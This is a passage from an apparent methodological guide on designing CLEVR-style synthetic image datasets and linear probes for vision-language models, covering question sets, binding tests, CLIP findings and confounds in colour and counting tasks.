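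Scrapbook, another recent generator, varies the questions more than the scenes. Araújo, Maia and Pedrini (2025) present it in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts*, where they argue that most visual question sets cover many concepts with only a few questions each. Scrapbook generates many differently worded questions about one concept, and the designer chooses the number and type of objects. This makes it suitable for testing whether a result holds when the questions are reworded.

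### Reusing CLEVR, rendering new scenes or drawing flat shapes

CLEVR's own questions are a good choice when the claim is about the answer to a question, or when the results need to be comparable with earlier work. Their licence permits reuse with credit. Johnson and colleagues released scene graphs and programs for the training and validation sets but not for the test set, so 85,000 images and 849,980 questions have full records. About 9% of CLEVR questions ask for a colour, so roughly 76,000 of the questions with full records should be colour questions. Many are long, and a researcher who isn't studying multi-step reasoning should select the ones with short programs.

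The object claim about colour, with its prompt "Is there a small cylinder in the image?", needs different questions because some of CLEVR's existence questions have the answer "no" and others may match several objects. The researcher can still use the existing images, searching their scene graphs for every image with exactly one small cylinder and writing the question from a template. The same procedure works for other unique descriptions that leave out the colour.

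Rendering new images is worthwhile when the existing ones can't provide the comparison, for example when a study needs pairs of scenes that differ only in the cylinder's colour, targets at fixed positions, or a rare combination that occurs as often as the others. CLEVR's code can render such scenes, but Ecosyste.ms' index page for it, *CLEVR Dataset Generation*, lists the repository as archived and last updated in August 2021. A commenter on nanlliu's notebook posted the rendering command and reported that it produced no images. It is sensible to render and inspect a few scenes before building a study around this code.

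Flat shapes are quick to draw, easy to place without overlap, and good enough for claims about colour, shape or position that don't depend on lighting or depth. They're a poor substitute for CLEVR for testing material. In Rizzoli and colleagues' single-object test, the best VLM identified the sheen correctly only 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing, while the best score for colour was 99%. If a sheen probe failed on such images, the researcher would have to find out whether the drawings showed the difference clearly enough.

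### What to save with each item

Later checks require more than the image, question and answer. The table lists what else to save, using the question about the cylinder to the left of the cube as an example.

| Record | Example | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Scene graph | All four objects with their attributes | Provides labels for other attributes and allows the scene to be rendered again with one change |
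| Program and its intermediate results | The seven steps above | Shows the question type and which objects the question refers to |
| Family and text template | An identifier for each | Helps test whether the wording predicts the answer |
| Target object | Object 1 | Provides the correct object for labels and for changes to the scene |
| Object positions | Ground coordinates, plus a box around each object in pixels | Locates the image tokens that cover the target |

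Existing files contain only part of this information. The shared CLEVR script saves the image name, question, program, answer and template, but has no separate field for the target. TensorFlow's packaged copy of CLEVR includes three-dimensional coordinates for each object, but these do not directly show which image patches the object covers.

For a question that asks for an attribute, the researcher can recover the target by rerunning the program and recording the object that enters the final query step. The program for "Is there a small cylinder in the image?" instead ends by testing whether a set is empty, so the researcher should confirm that the set contains exactly one object and save it as the target. Otherwise, a scene with one green and one red small cylinder could enter the data with an arbitrary colour label.

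## Building one question set for each attribute

Each question is saved with its program, so a researcher can sort a large collection by attribute automatically. A question whose last operation is "query colour" goes into the colour set, and questions ending in other operations are sorted the same way. Sheta and colleagues used six such sets in their CLEVR study.

| Set | Last operation | Sample question | Classes | Uniform chance |
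|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Query colour | "What colour is the small cylinder?" | 8 | 12.5% |
| Shape | Query shape | "What shape is the brown thing?" | 3 | 33.3% |
| Material | Query material | "What material is the cube?" | 2 | 50% |
| Size | Query size | "What size is the red sphere?" | 2 | 50% |
| Number | Count | "How many red cubes are there?" | 11 (0 to 10) | 9.1% |
| Yes/no | Exist, or compare two numbers or attribute values | "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?" | 2 | 50% |

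Johnson and colleagues report that always giving the most common count is right about 35% of the time on CLEVR's number set, so uniform chance is too low a baseline for that set.

The yes/no set doesn't isolate any attribute. Some of its questions ask whether an object exists ("Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing?"), some compare two counts ("Are there fewer cubes than red things?"), and others compare two objects. The answer "yes" can mean that a cube exists or that two spheres share a material. A probe that predicts whether the answer is "yes" across the whole set may detect little more than the model's upcoming reply.

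A single score for the set can also hide large differences in accuracy between kinds of question. Every system Johnson and colleagues tested scored about 50% when comparing the attributes of two objects, even one that was much better than the others at naming the attributes of a single object. A researcher interested in comparisons should at least give each kind of question its own set. Even in a set made up only of "same size" questions, the label describes a relation between two objects, so two small objects and two large objects both give "yes".

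### What the rest of the program requires

Sorting questions by their last operation fixes only which attribute the answer gives. "What colour is the small cylinder made of the same material as the big brown thing?" belongs in the colour set, but most of its program has nothing to do with the cylinder's colour. The table shows this program run on the four-object scene from the previous section, which contains a small green metal cylinder (object 1), a large brown metal cube (2), a small red rubber sphere (3) and a large blue rubber cylinder (4).

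| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scene | objects 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Filter size: large | objects 2 and 4 |
| 3 | Filter colour: brown | object 2 |
| 4 | Unique | object 2, as a single object |
| 5 | Same material | object 1 |
| 6 | Filter size: small | object 1 |
| 7 | Filter shape: cylinder | object 1 |
| 8 | Unique | object 1, as a single object |
| 9 | Query colour | green |

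To follow this program, a model needs the sizes of several objects, the colour of the cube, the materials of both metal objects and the shape of the cylinder. If a colour probe fails on such questions, an error in any of these could be the reason. Comparing scores between sets is also risky, because a lower score for colour than for shape may only mean that the colour set contains longer questions.

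### A graded series of questions

A researcher can separate these requirements by asking for the same attribute in increasingly demanding ways.

| Step | Scene | Question | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object alone | Only the small green cylinder | "What colour is the object?" | Detecting the colour |
| A named object among others | All four objects | "What colour is the small cylinder?" | Finding the object that fits a description |
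| One spatial relation | All four objects | "What colour is the cylinder to the left of the cube?" | Finding the cube and comparing positions |
| One same-attribute relation | All four objects | "What colour is the cylinder made of the same material as the cube?" | Finding the cube and comparing materials |

The answer is "green" every time, and the last three questions share one picture and one target. If the image comes before the question, the activations at the image tokens are identical for all three, so a drop between these steps can't come from the picture or from how the model encoded it. Suppose a probe at the last prompt position recovers the colour when the question says "the small cylinder" but not when it says "the cylinder to the left of the cube". The model encoded the colour well enough for the first question, so it probably failed to find the right object for the second.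 It may not have found the cube, or it may have confused left and right.

A drop between the first two steps is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to link the colour to the right object, or the other objects may have hidden part of the cylinder. Keeping the cylinder's position and lighting the same, and using only scenes in which nothing covers it, rules out the second explanation.

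The same-attribute step isn't always harder than the spatial one, so each should be compared with the named-object step. Johnson and colleagues' best system did worse on questions with one same-attribute relation, answering 78% correctly, against 93% of attribute questions with one spatial relation. They suggest that same-attribute questions require the system to keep one object's attribute in memory while it examines the others. The series can continue with two-relation questions. The same system scored 92% when the second relation started from the object found by the first, and 74% when the question had two separate branches and asked for the object that satisfied both. These figures are answer accuracies from systems much older than current VLMs, so the gaps may differ in size in a probing study today.

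To be comparable, the steps need the same number of training items and the same mix of answers. Otherwise, a drop in performance may only reflect a smaller or less balanced training set.

### Effective questions

Johnson and colleagues use the term *effective question* for the shortest version of a program that still gives the original answer on a scene. To find it, they remove progressively more operations from the start of the program, each time giving the first remaining operation every object in the scene as input.

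In a shortened program, "unique" passes on whatever set it receives and the later operations apply to every object in it, so the final query returns a set of colours. The shortened program gives the same answer as the original if this set contains only the original colour.

Their example scene has a large brown cube at the back, a grey cylinder in front of it and a small brown cube at the front. The question is "What colour is the cube behind the cylinder?"

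| Operations removed | What remains | Objects found | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The cube behind the cylinder | Large cube | Brown |
| Filter shape: cylinder | Any cube behind another object | Large cube | Brown |
| The above and "unique" | Any cube behind another object | Large cube | Brown |
| The above and "relate: behind" | Any cube | Both cubes | Brown |
| The above and "filter shape: cube" | Any object | All three objects | Brown and grey |

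The fourth row is the shortest version that still gives only brown, so the question is effectively "What colour is the cube?" The original program has seven operations and this one has four. A model that confused "behind" with "in front of" would still answer brown. The item is therefore acceptable in a colour set but doesn't belong in the spatial step of the graded series.

Making the small cube green would rule out "What colour is the cube?", but not the version in the second row. Nothing stands in front of the small cube, so the large one would still be the only cube behind another object. If the researcher also adds a sphere at the very front, both cubes are behind something and have different colours, so only the full program gives brown.

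The long question about the small cylinder and the big brown thing also reduces to a shorter one. The four-object scene has only one small cylinder, so the effective question is "What colour is the small cylinder?", which takes five operations instead of nine. On this scene, the long question tests only what the named-object step tests, although its wording includes a comparison of materials. The researcher should run the procedure on every item and assign each one to the step that matches its effective question.

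The procedure only tests removing operations from the start of a program, so it can miss an unnecessary operation near the end. Deleting each filter and relation in turn finds more of these operations.

### Questions answerable from position in the image

A system can answer some spatial questions from the target's position in the picture, without comparing two objects. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. If the picture has only one purple cube in its lower half, the system can find the cube there and ignore the sphere.

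To detect such questions, the researchers change the relation operations so that "left" returns everything in the left half of the image, whatever object the question refers to, and the other three relations return their own halves. If the program still gives the original answer, absolute position is sufficient. When they excluded these questions, their best system did significantly worse at naming attributes.

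The spatial question in the graded series, "What colour is the cylinder to the left of the cube?", fails this check on the four-object scene. The cube stands near the centre, with the green cylinder to its left and the blue one to its right, so looking for a cylinder in the left half of the picture is enough to answer "green". The question also has a shorter effective version, because the green cylinder is the only cylinder to the left of anything.

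Moving the objects solves both problems. If the order from left to right is green cylinder, cube, blue cylinder, red sphere, and only the sphere is in the right half, then the left half contains two cylinders of different colours. Both cylinders are also to the left of something, so the cube is now needed to tell them apart.

### Size and number

A size label in CLEVR refers to the object's true size, but its height in the picture also depends on its distance from the camera. Doubling the distance roughly halves the height. A large object far away can therefore look as small as a small one nearby.

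Large objects in CLEVR may rarely be far enough away to look as small as the small ones. A scene record in a GitHub issue lists object centres at heights of 0.7 or 0.35, which suggests that large objects are twice as tall as small ones. A large object would then have to be twice as far away as a small one to look the same height. The record also appears to give distances from the camera of 9.4 for a large object and 10.7 for a small one. At those distances the large object looks about 2.3 times as tall, so a probe that detected only apparent size would classify both correctly.

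A high score on such scenes can't show whether the model corrects for distance. To test that, the researcher needs scenes with more depth, in which distant large objects and nearby small ones have the same height in pixels. A probe that relied on apparent size would do no better than chance on those objects. If the claim is about apparent size, height in pixels is a better label than "small" or "large".

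Number poses a different difficulty because a softmax probe treats the 11 counts as unrelated classes, so predicting 4 when the answer is 3 is as wrong as predicting 10. The probe also needs enough training items for each count, and items with high counts are hard to supply because the questions cover only some of the objects in a scene.

The researcher can instead train a regression probe, which predicts a single number with a formula such as *w* · *h* + *b*, where *w* is one trained vector and *b* is one trained number. This accounts for the order of the counts and treats near misses as smaller errors than far ones. However, it assumes that each additional object shifts the activations by about the same amount along one direction. A model could encode 2 and 3 in clearly different ways without meeting this assumption.

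Classification and regression probes also need different baselines. If counts from 0 to 10 are equally common, random guessing is 9.1% accurate in classification. In regression, always predicting 5 gives an average error of about 2.7 objects, so an average error of 2 is only a modest improvement. If the dataset can't provide enough high counts, it is better to restrict the set to a smaller range, such as 0 to 4, which raises chance accuracy in classification to 20%.

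### Binding a colour to its object

Binding is the link between an attribute and the object that has it. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) distinguishes two abilities that binding requires. A model recognises concepts if it scores every colour and shape in the scene above every absent one. It recognises objects if it scores every combination in the scene, such as "red cube", above every absent combination.

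Recognising the colours and shapes in a scene isn't enough to distinguish a red cube with a blue sphere from a blue cube with a red sphere, so such pairs are a good test of binding. The researcher should also vary which object is on the left, giving four scenes for each pair of colours.

| | Cube on the left | Cube on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | red | red |
| Blue cube, red sphere | blue | blue |

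The cells show the correct label for the cube's colour. A probe that detected only which colours were present would make the same prediction for all four scenes and get at most two right. A probe that always reported the colour on the left would also get two right. The relevant baseline for these scenes is therefore 50%, and a score at that level would not be evidence of binding, even though chance for a colour probe with eight classes is 12.5%.

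Questions about existence can also test binding if the absent combination uses a colour and a shape that are both in the picture. For example, "Is there a red cube?" works for a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere. In a student project, *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, Ravi Shankar Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-VL-4B about shapes, colours and combinations of the two in simple drawings. Their probes confirmed combinations that were present more reliably than they rejected absent ones, which they interpreted as a sign of limited binding.

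The evidence is weak because a probe that predicted "present" too often would show the same pattern. The probes also used attention maps, which record how strongly each position draws on the others, rather than the activations themselves. It is still useful to report accuracy separately for present and absent combinations, as the students did.

### What CLIP's embeddings contain

The best-known results on binding come from CLIP, a model with separate encoders for images and text. Each encoder produces a single vector, or embedding, and training on 400 million image-text pairs made the embeddings of matching pairs similar. CLIP doesn't generate text, so to classify a picture, a researcher compares its embedding with those of several captions and picks the caption whose embedding is most similar.

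*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CLEVR-style images with five possible captions each. With a single object in the picture, CLIP chose the correct caption, such as "red cube", 92.4% of the time. With two objects, it scored 31.4%. Two of the wrong captions in the two-object test swapped the objects' attributes, giving "red sphere" and "yellow cube" for a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere.

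CLIP's 31.4% is above the 20% expected from guessing among five captions, but a model could score about this well without binding. If it recognised concepts but couldn't bind them, it could often reject the two captions that the researchers drew at random, and guessing among the other three gives 33.3%. Only 1.5% of CLIP's errors had both the colour and the shape wrong, which fits this explanation. These figures come from the colour-shape combinations that Lewis and colleagues held out to test the models they trained. CLIP had no extra training, and it scored 27.0% and 7.2% on the other two portions of the two-object data.

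CLIP scored 0% on the held-out images for captions such as "cube behind cylinder". This is well below chance and suggests that it consistently ranked the wrong captions higher. All the held-out images showed a cylinder in front of a cube, so a model that always ranked the opposite description higher would get every one wrong.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025) added a fourth shape to the benchmark. They dropped "front" and "behind" because even people often struggled to judge which object was further forward. CLIP's accuracy again fell sharply, from 87.4% with one object to 34.3% with two, even though the single-object test offered all 32 combinations as captions and the two-object test offered only five. ViLT, which processes the image and text together, reached 83.5% on the two-object test after additional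 training, so not every model that matches images with text has this difficulty.

These tests measure whether CLIP can match a picture to a caption. If it fails, the image embedding may lack the link between colour and shape, or the text embedding may represent that link differently. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) separated these possibilities in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* by probing each embedding on its own. They rendered 5,000 CLEVR scenes with two objects of different shapes and trained a linear probe for each shape. The cube probe, for example, predicted the colour of the cube.

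| Test on two-object CLEVR scenes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choosing between the correct caption and one with swapped colours | 58% (chance 50%) |
| Colour probes on image embeddings | 96% |
| Colour probes on text embeddings | 100% |

The captions here described both objects, as in "yellow sphere and red cube". Koishigarina and colleagues argue that captions for a single object are an unfair test of CLIP. Given a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong caption "yellow cube" includes a property of each object, while the correct caption "yellow sphere" leaves out the cube. CLIP did badly with both kinds of caption, so the single-object captions don't explain its failure.

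Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probe scores with a chance level of 12%, which is too low for a claim about binding. Their two objects can have the same colour, which should happen in an eighth of the scenes if all combinations are equally common. A probe that detected only which colours were present would be right in those scenes and in half of the others, or about 56% overall. The 96% for images is also far above this level, so the main result still holds.

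They also trained new encoders to identify which colours were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text, and the researchers concluded that such encoders lack the structure needed for binding. But both scores are above 56%. Training an encoder to identify colours doesn't force it to discard the links between colours and shapes, and the text encoder in particular seems to have kept many of them.

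Adding objects to the scene lowered the accuracy of the image probes from about 90% to about 60%, while the text probes stayed above 80%. Part of the decline may come from the scoring, because a shape can occur several times in larger scenes and a prediction was correct only if it included every colour that shape appeared in.

In another experiment, a probe had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects. This is weaker evidence of binding than the swapped pairs, because swapping the colours of a cube and a sphere leaves every total unchanged, while the red sphere changes the totals. Without it, the scene has as many red objects as cubes, and with it there is one more red object than there are cubes. A probe could in principle use that difference, at least in small scenes, although this seems unlikely with 35 objects.

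Uselis and colleagues suggest why the probes succeed while caption matching fails. They found that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. On CLEVR images, these sums accounted for about 80% of the variation in the embeddings, and probes on the sums still identified the objects with 96% accuracy.

The object vectors themselves can't be simple sums of a colour vector and a shape vector. If they were, a red cube with a blue sphere would give

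*v*(red) + *v*(cube) + *v*(blue) + *v*(sphere)

and so would a blue cube with a red sphere. No probe could distinguish the two scenes. The vector for "red cube" must therefore contain something beyond "red" plus "cube", and a linear probe can learn to detect it. Uselis and colleagues found that this extra part follows no simple rule in CLIP and differs from one combination to the next. The image and text encoders therefore have little reason to represent it in the same way.

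Koishigarina and colleagues largely corrected the mismatch by multiplying every text embedding by one trained matrix, which raised accuracy on swapped captions from 58% to 95%. The training scenes in that experiment included every combination of colour and shape. When they repeated the training on Lewis and colleagues' data, which leaves some combinations out of training, the method scored only 1.3%.

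## Finding and removing other ways to predict the answer

A probe may predict the correct label from a confound, which is anything other than the property under test that helps predict the label. For example, a short description in a question can be a sign that the answer is "yes", and a crowded scene is more likely than an empty one to contain something green. A probe learns whatever predicts the label, so the researcher has to look for confounds before training it.

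### What the question gives away

A prompt that names the target's colour reveals the answer, but wording can also help in less obvious ways. A question-only baseline, a classifier that is given the question but not the image, measures how much the wording helps. Johnson and colleagues ran two on CLEVR. One always gives the most common answer for the question type. The other is an LSTM, a network that processes the question word by word and learns from the training items to predict the answer.

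| Question type | Uniform chance | Most common answer | LSTM, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query colour | 12.5% | about 12.5% | about 12.5% |
| Query shape | 33.3% | about 33.3% | about 33.3% |
| Query material or size | 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Compare two objects' attributes | 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Existence | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Counting | 9.1% | 35% | 42% |

On the full dataset, then, the wording gives a colour probe almost no help. It helps more with existence questions, where the LSTM is right 60% of the time even though "yes" and "no" are equally common. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the number of filters in the question explains this. A scene of six objects with random attributes contains a cube 91% of the time, a red cube 23% of the time and a large red cube 12% of the time, so each extra adjective makes "no" more likely.

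The generator balances the answers within each question family, but one family can contain both short and long questions. A family might have 50 short questions, 30 of which have the answer "yes", and 50 long ones, 20 of which do. This family is balanced, but a classifier that answers "yes" to short questions and "no" to long ones will be right 60 times out of 100.

Counting questions also have too few high counts. The generator pushes the answers towards an even distribution but cannot reach it, so always guessing the most common answer scores 35%. Longer descriptions match fewer objects, which probably accounts for much of the LSTM's extra seven points.

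A number probe that receives the question therefore has to beat the question-only score of 42%, not uniform chance of 9.1%. Two of Johnson and colleagues' systems combined image features with the LSTM and scored about the same as the LSTM alone, so the images contributed almost nothing. Compared with 9.1%, both would have seemed passable at counting. Theodoridis and colleagues put probe scores on a common scale with the formula (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the accuracy and *c* is chance. Johnson and colleagues' best system scored 52%, which becomes 0.47 if *c* is uniform chance and 0.17 if *c* is the question-only score.

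The 42% applies to CLEVR's complete set of counting questions. A researcher who selects some of them, or writes new ones, needs to train a new baseline on the same items that the probe will use. The baseline also has to be good enough to reveal the bias. On questions that compare two counts, such as "Are there fewer cubes than red things?", the LSTM did better than always guessing the most common answer, probably because longer descriptions tend to match smaller sets. A baseline that averaged the question's word vectors did no better than chance, because averaging loses track of which words describe which set.

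It is also worth running the VLM itself without a useful picture. The researcher replaces every image with the same plain grey one, gives the model the original questions and trains the same kind of probe on the resulting activations. Any accuracy above chance then comes from the wording as this particular model encodes it. (A control that shuffles labels within each question template serves a related purpose.)

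The most thorough fix is to ask each question about several images and make every answer equally common for that exact wording. For example, "How many red things are there?" could be asked about five images that contain zero, one, two, three and four red objects, respectively. A classifier that sees only the question then can't exceed 20% accuracy. If the researcher has to use existing questions, a weaker fix is to balance the answers within each combination of template and number of filters.

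Text can be a problem for some attributes and not for others. In *Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?*, Salin, Farah and colleagues (2022) tested the leading vision-language models of the time on probing datasets designed to limit text bias. They concluded that the models combined text and image for colour, but seemed to rely more on biases in the text for the size and position of objects. In ordinary captions, the word "elephant" suggests a large object. A CLEVR cylinder is as likely to be small as large, so the word "cylinder" gives no such hint. The models in the study are older than the VLMs that researchers probe today, but a clean question-only result for colour still does not show that size is free of text bias.

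### What the rest of the scene gives away

Dahlgren Lindström, in *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*, describes separate probing tasks for the object categories in a photograph and for the number of objects in it. The two labels are related, because a picture with more objects has more chances to include any given category. In CLEVR we can work out how strong the relation is. A randomly coloured object is not green with probability 7/8, so among *n* such objects at least one is green with probability

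1 − (7/8)ⁿ

| Number of objects | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is green | 23% | 33% | 49% | 61% | 70% |

Scenes with more objects are more likely to contain something green, so a probe for "the scene contains something green" can improve its accuracy by using the number of objects. If scenes with two to nine objects are equally common, a rule that predicts "green" whenever there are six or more objects is right 63% of the time without detecting any colour.

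This affects the background-colour score of 0.87 that Fedzechkina and colleagues reported for Qwen3-VL-8B. Their scenes have two to nine background objects, and scenes with more objects contribute more questions. With that mix, the same rule would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.61. The number of objects alone therefore can't explain the probe's score, but 0.61 is a fairer baseline than 0.50.

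Conversely, a probe for number can improve its accuracy by using the variety of colours, because three random objects show 2.6 different colours on average and ten show 5.9.

The researcher repairs the colour-presence task by keeping equal numbers of scenes with and without the colour at each object count. Out of 1,000 random two-object scenes, about 234 contain green, so the researcher keeps those and 234 of the others. Out of 1,000 nine-object scenes, only about 301 lack green, so the researcher keeps those and 301 that contain it. The number of objects then doesn't help predict whether green is present, because half the scenes at every count contain it.

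One selection of scenes can't do this for all eight colours. Two objects show at most two colours, so on average each colour can be present in at most a quarter of two-object scenes, and each colour therefore needs its own balanced selection. A simpler option is to use the same number of objects in every scene, which removes the cue but limits the claim to scenes with that many objects.

The object claim, that the activations carry the colour of the small cylinder, has a different weakness. A probe that can read which colours the objects have, but not which object has which, could beat uniform guessing by picking one object's colour at random. With *n* objects, it would pick the target's colour with probability 1/*n*, and when it picked another object's, the two colours would still match an eighth of the time. Its accuracy would be 42% for three objects and 21% for ten, or 28% on average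 if all sizes from three to ten are equally common. A colour probe that scores 25% on such scenes therefore doubles the 12.5% expected from uniform guessing, but that score isn't evidence that it can find the target.

Correlations between the attributes of a single object are another possible cue. CLEVR avoids them by drawing attributes at random, but Johnson and colleagues deliberately added one in an altered version. Every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan, while spheres could have any colour. They trained systems on these scenes and tested them on scenes with the two palettes swapped. The best system had evidently learned to use shape to predict colour, because its accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%, while its accuracy on spheres stayed about the same.

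Filtering a dataset, for instance by keeping only questions with short programs, can accidentally create a correlation between the label and another attribute or the number of objects. After every round of filtering, it makes sense to count how often each value of the label occurs with each value of the other attributes and with each number of objects.

### Cues that change with number

The number of objects is the hardest attribute to isolate, because adding an object changes the picture in several other ways. The objects cover more of the background, and on a white background they make the picture darker on average. They also have to spread over a wider region or be closer together. The total area of the objects equals their number multiplied by their average size, so a single set of images can't vary the number while holding both total area and average size fixed.

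The best a designer can do is make several sets of images in which different cues correlate with the number of objects. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 10,800 images for *NumerosityVLM*, showing apples, butterflies and human figures on a white canvas of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The images cover 12 numbers (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100) and six conditions. The last two columns of the table give the average accuracy of a stronger and a weaker group of VLMs that had to choose the right number from a list, where guessing is right about 8% of the time. The stronger group is two Qwen3-VL models, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision, and the weaker group is CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3-1B.

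| Condition | What stays fixed | What still changes as number rises | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Object size | Total area rises | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Size-Incongruent | Total area | Object size falls | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Space-Incongruent | Object size and, roughly, the length of the outline around the group | Total area and density rise | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Texture-Ablated (plain silhouettes) | Object size | Total area rises | 72.1% | 18.2% |
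| Shape-Ablated (coloured dots) | Object size | Total area rises | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Color-Ablated (grey dots) | Object size | Total area rises | 80.9% | 17.8% |

The three "ablated" conditions reuse the positions and sizes from the Baseline images, so they remove details of appearance but keep all the cues from area and spread. The grey dots also keep the brightness of the coloured ones. The Space-Incongruent condition can't work for the lowest numbers of objects, since a single small object cannot have as long an outline as a group of a hundred.

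Fixing the total area or the spread made little difference to the stronger models, but fixing the total area improved the weaker ones by 12 points, possibly because the objects were easier to see. A Baseline object is 50 pixels wide, and CLIP shrinks the picture to 224 pixels, which leaves the object about 11 pixels wide, a third of the width of one of CLIP's patches. In the Size-Incongruent images, a single object is 500 pixels wide. Changing one cue can therefore make the task easier or harder for reasons unrelated to number.

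These results don't rule out that a probe relies on area. Fu and colleagues didn't train the VLMs on the images, so the models couldn't learn from them that area increases with number, but a probe can learn this during its training. Fu and colleagues trained their linear probes only on the coloured dots, which are all the same size, so one dot covers about 0.24% of the canvas and a hundred cover about 24%. Some of the probes received the average of all patch activations, which shifts as dots cover more of the picture. Fu and colleagues conclude that information about number appears early in the vision encoder, but a probe that detected only the total area of the dots could give the same result.

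Fu and colleagues' images can be used to test whether a probe relies on number or on a cue that varies with it. The objects in every Size-Incongruent image cover 250,000 pixels in total, the same area as 100 objects in the Baseline condition. A probe that had learned from Baseline images to use total area would therefore predict 100 for every Size-Incongruent image. If the researcher trained on Size-Incongruent images and tested on Baseline ones, a probe that used object size would also predict 100 every time, because Baseline objects are 50 × 50 pixels, the size that goes with 100 objects in the training data. A probe that used number itself might lose some accuracy when the objects look different, but there would be no reason for it to predict 100 every time.

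CLEVR scenes allow a similar test, since they mix large and small objects. If a large object is twice as tall as a small one, it covers about four times the area at the same distance. Sets of eight objects (all small), five (four small and one large) and two (both large) then cover roughly the same area. The researcher can train the probe on ordinary scenes and test it on sets matched for area. For "How many red things are there?", the researcher matches the area of the red objects, not of all the objects.

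Another check needs no new images. Fu and colleagues record each image's object size, total area, spread and sparsity. A researcher can train a small classifier on such measurements, plus average brightness, and compare its accuracy with the probe's. If the classifier is about as accurate as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model represents number. The same check works for a probe that tests whether a scene contains a large object, because such scenes tend to have more covered area.

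### Scenes that differ in one attribute

Balancing works only for confounds that the researcher has thought of. Counterfactual pairs, in which two scenes are identical except for one attribute, such as the colour of the small cylinder, can remove many others. *Towards a better Understanding of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salin, 2023) recommends examples with minimal differences and notes that synthetic images give greater control over small variations.

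To make a pair, the researcher copies the scene graph, changes the cylinder's colour from "green" to "red" and renders both versions. Both renderings must use the same random camera and light settings, and both pictures get the same question. Everything the two scenes share, including the number of objects, their positions and the wording, occurs equally often with both labels and so can't help predict them. The same holds for an eight-class probe if each scene has eight versions, one for each colour. All versions of a scene must be on the same side of the train/test split.

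A pair of pictures that differ only in the cylinder's colour also differ in which colours they contain, so the pair supports the scene claim but doesn't test binding. To test binding, the researcher swaps the colours of the cylinder and another object, which changes two entries in the scene graph but keeps the same colours in the picture.

Salin uses small changes to test both consistency, meaning that a model responds when relevant content changes, and robustness, meaning that its performance does not suffer when unrelated content changes. Both ideas transfer to probes. If a brown cube turns blue while a cylinder stays green, a good probe for the cylinder's colour should still predict green, and a probe that changes its prediction is using information about the cube.

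Changing one entry in the scene graph can still alter other parts of the picture.

| Attribute changed | What else may change |
|---|---|
| Colour | The target's brightness and its reflection in nearby metal objects |
| Material | Highlights on the target, and the reflections of its neighbours in it |
| Shape | The target's outline and shadow, and how much it hides of other objects |
| Size | The same as for shape, plus the height of the target's centre |
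| Position | The target's apparent size, its spatial relations and which objects overlap |

Some of these changes are part of the attribute itself. A metal object has highlights, and a probe for material may legitimately use them. Whether the other changes matter depends on the claim. A red reflection in the cube isn't a serious problem if a researcher wants to show that the patches covering the cylinder carry its colour. But if the claim is that this information spreads from the cylinder to other patches inside the model, the reflection could produce the same result without any spreading.

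The researcher should therefore check each pair after rendering, starting with the label. Running the question's program on both scene graphs shows whether the answer changes as intended and whether the question is still well posed. For example, "What material is the small cylinder?" no longer has an answer if the new version makes the only small cylinder large.

The next check is visibility, which CLEVR's rendering script measures by giving every object a unique flat colour, rendering the scene without lighting and counting the pixels of each colour. The script uses the counts to reject scenes with hidden objects, but a researcher can also compare them between the two members of a pair. Changing the target's colour or material should leave every object's count the same. If the target's size or shape changes, a lower count for a neighbour means that the target now hides more of it.

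Subtracting one picture from the other reveals side effects, such as shadows and reflections, as differences outside the target's outline. To test whether these side effects reveal the attribute, the researcher can cover the target with a grey box of the same size in both pictures, run the model again and train a probe on the covered versions. Accuracy clearly above chance means that the rest of the picture reveals the attribute. Moving the neighbouring objects further away, or making them rubber so that they reflect less, should lower that accuracy.

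Theodoridis and colleagues made many such decisions for their simulated street scenes. They left out night-time scenes for almost every concept so that the objects would be visible. For the task of identifying which of a truck's blinkers was on, they allowed night but excluded sunsets, because the blinker could be very hard to see. They dropped the nearest distance for pedestrians at the side of the road, because the pedestrian fell outside the camera's view. Without these exclusions, a low probe score might have meant only that the picture didn't show the difference.

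In their counting scenes, Theodoridis and colleagues added pedestrians or traffic barrels one at a time, from zero to four, and kept everything else the same. But each added barrel also adds orange surface to the picture, so the scenes can't differ in number alone. The probes scored slightly higher on barrels than on pedestrians. The researchers attribute this to the arrangement, since the barrels always stood side by side while pedestrians could overlap. But the row also gets wider with each barrel, and a probe could use its width to predict the count. Counterfactual scenes for number therefore still need the comparisons of area and spread described above.

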